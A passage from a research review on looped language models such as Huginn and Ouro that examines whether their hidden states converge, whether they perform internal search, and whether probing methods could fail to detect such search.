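Studies of looped language models have mostly examined whether the state settles. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) compares four models, using the state after 128 iterations as a reference. The states of Huginn (Geiping and colleagues' model), Parcae and a converted Llama model settle quickly, while Ouro's state keeps drifting. In the models whose states settle, each layer in the block has its own stable state, so every iteration repeats the same cycle of states across the layers.

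*Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) reports a result that fits this difference. Reusing the final iteration's attention keys and values in the other iterations hardly affected Huginn's accuracy on grade-school maths problems but made Ouro's accuracy collapse.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) uses derivatives to estimate which words a model's state would make more likely later in the run. For a prompt asking for the capital of the country famous for sushi, Huginn's state already favoured "Tokyo" after two or three iterations and continued to do so through all 16. Ouro instead removed such information at the end of each iteration and recomputed it in the next. Both models took longer to settle when the task was harder.

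Huginn reaches its answer early on this prompt, so the later iterations have little left to compute. Once a state stops changing completely, the loop cannot test new candidates. A model might still search before that point, and some developers now train models to reach a stable state. The model in *Solve the Loop* (2026), for example, iterates until its state almost stops changing. Ouro's continued drift is no better evidence of search than the maze network's endless alternation.

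These results do not test for search directly, because they concern whether the state is stable and when a single answer appears. The sushi question requires two facts but no choice between routes to the answer. The hidden states of LOTUS, discussed earlier, are somewhat closer to evidence of search because they gave some probability to numbers from other valid solutions. But those probabilities may reflect uncertainty about the next number rather than a comparison of complete solutions.

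### Could these tests miss a search?

The Sokoban work provides the best argument that a language model could contain scores for competing plans that researchers fail to detect. In 2024 a probe of a Sokoban network found no values for competing plans, but a year later a closer study of the same network found activations that arguably serve as those values. The network has only 1.29 million parameters, and the researchers knew the rules of the game and what a plan would look like. Failing to find scores in a language model with billions of parameters would therefore be weak evidence that there are none. This argument depends on accepting the later interpretation of the activations.

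Probes also require researchers to guess what the candidates are. In Sokoban, they can label each square with the next push that actually occurs. It is much less clear how to label a half-formed argument in a language model. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) uses two methods that decode Huginn's hidden states into words. Both could miss a candidate that does not correspond to a likely next word.

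Averaging over many tokens could also hide a rare search, just as Ren and Liu's average error hid the sudden solutions in sudoku. Easy questions may never trigger a search. A test of whether the state has settled could miss a small counter, as could a convergence-based stopping rule.

None of this is evidence that looped language models do search, and looser criteria would make it easier to mistake dead-end filling for search. Researchers could instead measure how often their methods miss search by testing them on a network known to do it, such as the hand-built Loom running its Sudoku program. If probes and decoding methods missed the search there, their negative results on trained models would be weak evidence against search. Detecting it would be only modestly reassuring, because Loom stores its data much more tidily than a trained network probably would.
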